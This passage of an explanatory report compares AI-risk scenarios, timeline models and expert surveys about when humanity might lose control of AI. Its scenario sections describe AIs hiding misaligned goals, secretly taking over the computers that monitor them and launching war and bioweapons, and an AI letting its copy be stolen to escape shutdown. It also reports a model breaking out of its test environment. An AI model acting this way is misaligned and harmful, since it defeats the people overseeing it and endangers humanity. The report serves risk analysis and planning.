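Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the definition. Humanity survives and becomes rich, but it permanently loses most of its potential. That loss is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even though hardly anyone alive at the time would notice it. By that definition, the last good opportunity to prevent the catastrophe was in early October, when better security could have stopped the theft.

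The story doesn't show that having more companies leads to a better outcome, because it also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government more competent than in AI 2027. The lead author writes that he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which is partly why one company succeeds at it. A reader doubted that four deaths would change anyone's mind and guessed it would take about 10,000. The point about the shutdown is more robust, because an order to switch off an AI works only if the people giving it control every machine that has a copy.

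### A president's choice in 2029

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what Kokotajlo and his co-authors think governments should do rather than what they expect. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree on "Plan A", a slowdown that each can verify, which delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

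In the story, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on. Kokotajlo described the main options to Lawfare in August 2026:

- **Plan D:** race to superintelligence as fast as possible.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months, while keeping ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** do the same, but also hold China back, for example by sabotage.
- **Plan A:** agree with China on a verified slowdown.
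- **Plan S:** agree with China to shut AI development down.

Under Plan A, the two countries find the world's AI chips and put them in data centres that both can inspect. Companies publish their research and how they train new models. AI keeps improving under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts. The countries then hold it at that level while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment.

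A choice in 2029 will be early enough only if AI hasn't advanced too far by then. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so his forecast implies about an even chance that AI research will already run without people. He told Lawfare that getting from there to superintelligence might take from a few months to a year. If automation is complete at the end of 2028, the president would have until the end of March 2029 if that step takes three months, or until the end of 2029 if it takes a year. Larsen's forecast leaves more time, as his median date for superintelligence is 2030.

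Inspectors also need equipment that can check what a data centre is doing. Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the equipment would take one or two years to get ready. To have it working by the end of 2029, engineers would have to start between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, before the president who needs it takes office. The president could therefore decide in time to sign an agreement but too late to have the equipment needed to enforce it.

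China has to want the agreement too, and because it is behind the United States, it has good reason to accept an enforced tie. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the Plan A team concedes that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to agree.

Finally, the agreement has to last for about ten years. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two, while the main nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia held for decades. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* calls the guesses behind this calculation plausible but uncertain. It expects AI to make political decisions more thoughtful on roughly the schedule in the story,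 but notes that even in the story the improvement comes "just barely" in time.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect this to happen. After an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. Together, these figures imply about a 15% chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, so the slowdown could begin before the two countries reach a deal.

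### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a broken agreement could be more dangerous than no agreement. Under Plan A, the world keeps making chips but holds back AI software. By Davidson's reading of the plan, the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much in 2040. If a country then broke the agreement and let AI improve itself, the AI would improve much faster than it would have in 2030.

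The size of the speedup depends on how much faster research goes when computing power grows tenfold. Davidson uses a factor of five, which he attributes to the Plan A team, while Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a factor of about three. The table applies both factors to a process that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration with a factor of five | Duration with a factor of three |
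|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

By 2040, the point of no return could come within days of a country starting to cheat. Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize or destroy the other's. Each would also hold switches that could disable the other's chips.

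Davidson doubts that either side could detect cheating and destroy the data centres fast enough, but he worries most that they would choose not to destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works because each country holds back for fear of losing its own cities, whereas Plan A needs a country to be willing to attack even though it will lose its own data centres in return. By the later 2030s it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for a few days might be too late. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but this would take one of the most important decisions in the agreement away from people.

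He leans towards starting with the reverse policy, in which governments stop building chips and let software improve slowly. They could build more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy ones they already had. But large amounts of computing power make it easier to use AI that reasons in readable text, which is probably safer. Better software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

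A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't speed up some research, because a researcher has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. If a tenth of the year's work were like this, the process would still take at least five weeks in 2040. The review of Plan A adds that the danger depends on how well people understand alignment when the race restarts, and that this understanding should improve over several years of slowdown.

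These replies weaken Davidson's figures more than his argument. Davidson accepts that the build-up matters little to someone who thinks racing ahead would almost certainly end in extinction. It matters much more to someone who puts that risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a very fast takeoff. In either case, people could still lose control after the president's choice in 2029, whenever the agreement failed.

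### Losing influence without a decision

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control gradually, without a vote, theft or treaty. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. As AI takes over more of the work, that need disappears, and people can lose their influence even if no AI plots against them.

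In the economy, companies now have to pay workers and please customers. If AI does most of the work, people earn a smaller share of income and their spending has less effect on what companies produce. In culture, people now create, spread and choose among ideas, and ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out. If AI systems produce much of what people read and act as companions to many of them, culture can change regardless of whether the changes are good for people.

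Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxes AI companies and employs AI officials and police has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. Citizens might keep the right to vote while their votes have less and less effect on what the government does.

People normally use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this will become harder, because wealth influences politics and culture, and both influence the economy. Competition also discourages companies from keeping people in charge, since those that do may lose business to those that don't.

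Each step is also easy to defend. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations, or a ministry that lets it draft regulations, may serve the public better. People could reverse any one of these decisions, but reversing thousands of them at once might be impossible. The point of no return would then fall partway through a long decline, and even in hindsight it might be hard to tell which decade it fell in.

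People whose AI systems serve them faithfully could ask those systems for warnings and for help organising. That makes the outcome less certain, though a warning helps only if people can still act on it together. In this account, voters, companies and governments have time to respond, but none faces a deadline. The first harm people notice may be that their government has stopped responding to them, while incomes and health are still improving.

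### A takeover inside one company

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a much faster story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). He calls it his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and doesn't expect AI to advance as fast as it does in the story.

In one scenario, a company called OpenEye uses its AI, U3, to automate its own research. U3 improves quickly, its developers can no longer follow its reasoning, and it hides that its goals differ from theirs. It then secretly takes control of the company's computers, including the ones that monitor it. From that point, the staff can't rely on anything they see on their screens about U3. U3 later provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons, which kill most of humanity.

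OpenEye's leaders and security staff could have prevented this by keeping some monitoring that U3 couldn't alter. Once U3 controls the monitoring, they have no reason to think anything has changed. The public sees the harm only when the war and the disease begin. Agent-4 had to bargain because an aligned AI with more computing power was about to overtake it, but U3 has no such rival.

### The scenarios side by side

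| Scenario | Decisive event | Date | Who could still have acted | When harm becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, racing ending | A committee votes to keep using a misaligned AI | October 2027 | The committee, then the American and Chinese governments until December | Mid-2030 |
| Competing AIs | Agent-4 lets hackers steal a copy of it | Early October 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders and security staff | Four deaths months earlier, but the main loss is never obvious |
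| AI 2040 | A president decides whether to seek a verified slowdown | 2029 | The American and Chinese governments | No catastrophe, because the plan works |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None | None | Voters, companies and governments, while institutions still need people | Slowly, perhaps after it is too late |
| Clymer's story | U3 takes control of the computers that monitor it | Within two years of early 2025 | OpenEye's leaders and security staff | When the war and the disease begin |

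These dates depend heavily on what the writers assumed. The competing-AIs scenario keeps the 2027 date of the original so that readers can compare the two, although 2027 wasn't its creators' median forecast. *AI 2040* uses a later date partly because its authors wanted their scenarios to cover different years. The first three rows come from one organisation, so any agreement among them isn't independent evidence.

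A more useful difference between the scenarios is who needs to act. A campaign to persuade the next president might make Plan A possible, but it wouldn't help stop U3. Better security inside AI companies might do that, though it wouldn't help people keep their influence over the economy.

### Scenarios as evidence

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans for AI turn out to be flawed when someone works out in detail what would happen if people followed them. This test, which he calls "scenario scrutiny", has exposed weaknesses in his own work. When his colleagues dropped the assumption that Agent-4 would let people switch it off, the decisive event changed from the decision to shut the AI down to a theft a few weeks earlier.

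Writing out the steps can also reveal work that people need to start early. In the competing-AIs scenario, governments can enforce the treaty only because engineers have already developed ways to check what chips are doing. The lead author hadn't appreciated how important this work was until he wrote the story.

A scenario can also test a proposed warning sign. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a response from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin suggested that people who disagree about AI should agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. That trigger would come too late if events followed AI 2027, in which unemployment has risen by only one percentage point when the committee votes.

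None of this shows how likely a story is. As with the steps in AI 2027, each added detail makes the story less probable, but it can make it more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario also required an invasion.

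Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still the best available. Mowshowitz argues that whatever really happens will include some unlikely events, so a story without any would be even less realistic. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but a forecaster can't get the probability of losing control from a single story, because it depends on how many other stories end the same way, which one story doesn't show. Suppose each story has a 0.1% chance of coming true. If 300 different stories end in people losing control by 2030, the total risk is 30%, but if only 30 do, it is 3%.

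A scenario's outcome also depends on what its writer is able to work out. The competing-AIs scenario's lead author thought the AIs' bargain could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but he let it hold, largely because that was easier to model. He tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and was surprised to end up close to the hopeful ending of AI 2027. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something real about the world or his own lack of imagination.

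A plot usually needs a choice, such as a vote or an election. Slow change is much harder to dramatise, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument rather than a story with characters and dates. Someone who learns about AI risk mainly from scenarios may therefore expect a clear moment of decision, whether or not there will be one. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before its release, thought readers would fixate on the date 2040 and recommended removing the dates. He also found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism.

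One alternative is to write several scenarios together. CFG, a European think tank, planned its set systematically and revised it with outside experts. A set can include futures that would make a dull story, and it makes readers less likely to treat one of them as the forecast. But the experts still choose which futures to include, so three bad endings out of five don't imply a 60% chance of a bad outcome.

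## What models of AI capability say about the date

A written scenario follows one course of events, but forecasters can use a numerical model to simulate thousands and count how often AI reaches a milestone by each date. The AI Futures Project published such a model in December 2025, although none of the model's milestones is a point of no return. The project has revised its forecasts three times since. In the latest revision, from November 2026, all of its forecasters think AI will probably take over AI research from people in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

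### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates software research at a leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI learns to do the company's programming. This stage ends at a milestone called the Automated Coder, when the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

To date this milestone, the forecasters began with measurements by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR compares AI with skilled people on programming tasks to estimate the AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjusted the trend because growth in computing power may slow and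 AI already speeds up some of the research. They also thought the trend should steepen, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

The forecast date depends heavily on the guess about the required horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo guessed 3 years of human work, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, guessed about 125 years. If time horizons doubled steadily every five and a half months, going from 3 years to 125 would take about two and a half years. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog thought that even 10 years would be superhuman, because a software engineer does only about that much programming in a career.

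In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement to choose a direction, pick useful experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding speeds this up, but the need for computing power to run experiments limits the gain. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.

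In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. It becomes a Top-Expert-Dominating AI when it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence in the model, an AI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 150, a superintelligence would have to score 250.

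This self-improvement speeds up if research taste improves fast enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find, and dies out if it doesn't. In some simulations, AI advances from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, but in others the company needs more computing power first. In December, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three years.

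The forecasters based only some of the model's settings on data and guessed the rest. Kokotajlo called it the best existing model of this process, but he didn't trust it very much on the date of the Automated Coder, and he trusted it even less on the speed of takeoff.

### Two changes of direction

The December model gave later dates than the group's previous one. With median settings, the date for a slightly more demanding coding milestone moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the results using their own judgement, and their medians for the Automated Coder were late 2029 and 2032 respectively. Changes to the model had affected their views more than new evidence about AI had. In particular, they now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

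By April, Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept up the rapid growth in time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he required from 3 years to 1. If the doubling time stays at four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change in his median.

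### The August calculation

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method that doesn't need a required time horizon. They estimated the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they subtracted one and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is s now and S at the milestone, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

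T = d × log₂((S − 1) / (s − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The speed-up is 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, so more than half of the gain comes in the last six months or so.

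The table changes one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time.

| Change | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32 needed at the milestone | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Speed-up of 4 today | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up of 1.04 today | 44 months | April 2030 |

The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate AI's help by the same proportion, the doubling time stays the same, but today's speed-up is lower than they report. Today's speed-up affects the date more than the doubling time does. The average in Anthropic's April survey was 4, while Kokotajlo's lower bound, from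 an experiment by METR, was roughly 1.04. Starting from 4 gives a date more than two and a half years earlier than starting from 1.04.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI developer. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but he had guessed the important settings for all three methods. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before he set his own figures for the speed-up. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

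### How closely reality has followed AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also check events against AI 2027. For each measurable prediction, they compare how far reality has moved with how far the story had, then combine the results into a single pace. They estimated in April that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, an event two years into the story would happen after two years and eight months. They calculated that at this pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than the simple calculation gives.

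The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speedup in research from AI was only 17% of what the story had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is evidence that customers find the systems useful. In August the group said the 17% figure was low partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the story.

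Their biggest error in a measured prediction was about AI's prominence in public opinion. They also noted that, as far as they knew, China hadn't merged its AI projects, which it does in the story in mid-2026. These failures matter for the point of no return because they concern how people and governments respond. An average pace of 80% could therefore mean that the technology is nearly on schedule but politics is developing differently.

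### The November forecast

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Under their August model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

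In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. He and all his co-authors later thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also filtered the full model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up grew too fast in most of the remaining simulations to match both figures.

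Keeping only the simulations that match the observed result is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its settings are uncertain. But when a model gives that result a chance of less than 4%, its structure may be wrong, in which case the few matching simulations aren't a reliable guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. A main reason the December model gave later dates was its lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The November evidence suggests this change was an error, or at least went too far.

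### How far to trust the dates

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date, with a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The calculation was made in February 2026 from the rates of progress at that time, so it doesn't contradict the November evidence. It shows that very powerful AI could arrive in the early 2030s even if the faster feedback in the AI Futures Model never happens.

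The economic writer Tadepalli (2026) makes the stronger criticism, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not about the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that matches experts at everything else. People who expect that step to be slow usually say that AI would need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. The model treats the step as another AI research milestone, so faster research automatically brings it closer.

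Christiano disagrees with this view of the missing data. He argued in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. If he is right, a shortage of outside data could keep AI from doing every expert's job without delaying the point of no return much. In Clymer's story, for example, the AI secretly takes over the computers that monitor it, which requires skill at programming and deception but no knowledge of medicine or manufacturing. Tadepalli's objection is stronger if an AI has to run factories or armies before people lose control.

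At the end of November, Kokotajlo discussed the question with the AI researcher Ege Erdil. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. They agreed that even Erdil's lower estimate called for a serious plan.

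### What the forecasts assume about people

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be any. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but it leaves out the human response, which a point of no return depends on.

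Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 if nobody slows it down. If there is also a 25% chance that governments delay it past 2030, and the two are independent, the overall chance falls to 45% and the median date moves beyond 2030. They are unlikely to be independent, because faster progress could alarm governments into acting but would also leave them less time to do so.

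The response to AI could change the date more than any revision to the model has. The agreement in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 delays superintelligence by ten years. The model's largest revision, in December, moved its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is still useful to someone trying to cause one, because it describes what happens if they fail. But it doesn't estimate how much they could still change if they started in 2027, 2028 or 2029.

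### From an ability to a loss of control

For an AI takeover of the kind in AI 2027, a forecaster would need to estimate several further steps.

| Step | Existing estimates |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding and AI research | Dates from the AI Futures Model and its rivals |
| AI matches or surpasses people at nearly everything | Dates from the same model, which Tadepalli and Erdil think are too early |
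| The AI is misaligned, and developers fail to notice or correct it | Rough odds from Christiano and others |
| The AI gets enough access or authority to resist correction | Dates in scenarios |
| Companies and governments fail to stop it | Kokotajlo's 18% chance that governments adopt Plan A covers one possible response |
| A particular group can no longer make a significant difference | No measure of influence to base a date on |

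For the third step, Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will solve the problem while they improve themselves.

The fourth step depends on what people decide as well as on what AI can do. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that an AI escaping and copying itself was a danger, but he was more worried that people would voluntarily give power to AIs and find out too late that they were misaligned. A cautious company could delay handing over power for years after it had a Superhuman AI Researcher, while a careless one could put AI in charge of its own monitoring long before then.

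The steps also needn't happen in the order of the table, so a forecaster can't just add up how long each one takes. In Kokotajlo's 2020 stories about persuasion and profitable AI, the people who worry about AI could lose their influence while human programmers still have jobs. That loss of influence would not show up in a model of coding and research taste.

A point of no return may not have a median date. If highly capable AI is certain to arrive eventually, but there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned and nobody corrects it, and in that case a 70% chance that people fail to stop it, the chance of ever losing control this way is 35%. The cumulative probability therefore never reaches the 50% that defines a median. A forecaster could still estimate how much of the 35% falls before 2030, which is more useful for planning.

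### Dates for the point of no return itself

Few people have given explicit dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* pointed out that the December 2025 forecast put superintelligence in 2034 but didn't say when AI might destroy humanity. AI 2027 names December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control, but that date is part of a story. In his 2021 comment, Kokotajlo said only that transformative AI would follow the point of no return within five years. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2028, the point of no return could have come at any time since the end of 2023.

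Alexander's estimates come closest to a full forecast. His median date for AI that could do most knowledge work is 2034, and his median for the delay before humanity's point of no return is ten years. Adding the two gives a date in the early to mid-2040s, though he allows for a much longer delay.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return from five other events that people forecast, including visible AI takeover and human extinction. He defines it as the time when human decisions can no longer change how things play out "for practical purposes". He thinks humanity is unlikely to pass it in 2027, but that this is a realistic possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he thinks one could well arrive that year without people losing control by the end of it.

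In November, Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three without a slowdown. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply a better than 30% chance that superintelligence built within the year would take over before the year ended.

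An AI takeover can't come before the last chance to prevent it. Anyone who accepts Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover by November 2027 should therefore put the chance that humanity passes its point of no return by then at 10% or more. The figure should be higher if people could lose their last chance months or years before the takeover.

If Christiano is right about security, an AI company could lose its chance to slow down safely on the day its technology is stolen, even if its own AI is still under control. He thinks the companies' defences are too weak to keep very powerful AI, or the methods for building it, from leaking or being stolen. After a leak or theft, a company that noticed its AI misbehaving could find it very hard to stop, because a rival would have the same technology and could carry on. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models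 and research secrets.

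## What surveys, forecasting questions and simulation exercises can tell

Christiano, Mowshowitz and Alexander gave individual estimates, but surveys and forecasting tournaments have collected estimates from thousands of people. The organisers usually ask for a date when AI will reach some capability, but for loss of control they usually ask for a probability, either by some distant year or with no deadline. Nobody can work out from these probabilities when people would lose their last chance to prevent loss of control.

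### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast had given the same chance by 2060. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted this 13-year jump with a one-year shift between 2016 and 2022.

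The answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts got a date of 2047 when it asked about automating every task, and 2116 when it asked about automating every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be 69 years later. The method adds more uncertainty. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a curve to each set and then combined the curves. AI Impacts acknowledges that both steps involve judgement.

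*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also gives three versions of a survey question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

One version of the survey question has no deadline, another covers the next 100 years, and the third is about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, roughly 40 to 50% of the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more. The third version is the closest to a question about the point of no return, but it has no date, so a researcher who expects people to lose control in 2035 and die out in 2090 could give the same answer as one who expects both in 2090.

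The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which describes efforts to reduce this bias. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, half the respondents could be worried even if only a third of the field was.

### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) made predictions and tried to persuade one another, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. The tournament is known for an estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats. But the middle 90% of individual estimates ranged from less than one in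 a million to 37%, leaving out the seven people who answered exactly zero.

In June 2025 the institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall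 chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project expects comparable AI decades earlier.

A few weeks later, LEAP asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two rates of AI progress up to 2030.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
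|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But these figures are for the risk of deaths, which could come years after the point of no return, as they do in AI 2027.

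LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, which could alarm governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurred, the experts thought there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A campaign that relies on a disaster of this size to make politicians listen could therefore wait a long time.

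Other surveys count much smaller losses as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if people carried on as usual. Humanity could recover from either loss, so this result doesn't contradict LEAP's much lower figures.

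In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about control itself, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The question had no deadline. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *High Level Machine Intelligence negative for humanity*, is similarly vague about timing. On it, 29 forecasters gave a 59.6% chance of an extremely negative effect "in the long run". With so few forecasters, that number may mostly reflect who chose to answer.

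### How recent forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
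|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
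| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' latest survey, which more than 1,000 researchers took in December 2024. Its median date was about 28 years too late.

These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of his own forecasts assumed something between the old trend and the new one. One mistake about the trend could therefore make every forecast in the table wrong. Forecasters were right, however, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Their record is a good reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner than LEAP's medians suggest, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly people will respond.

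Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9.

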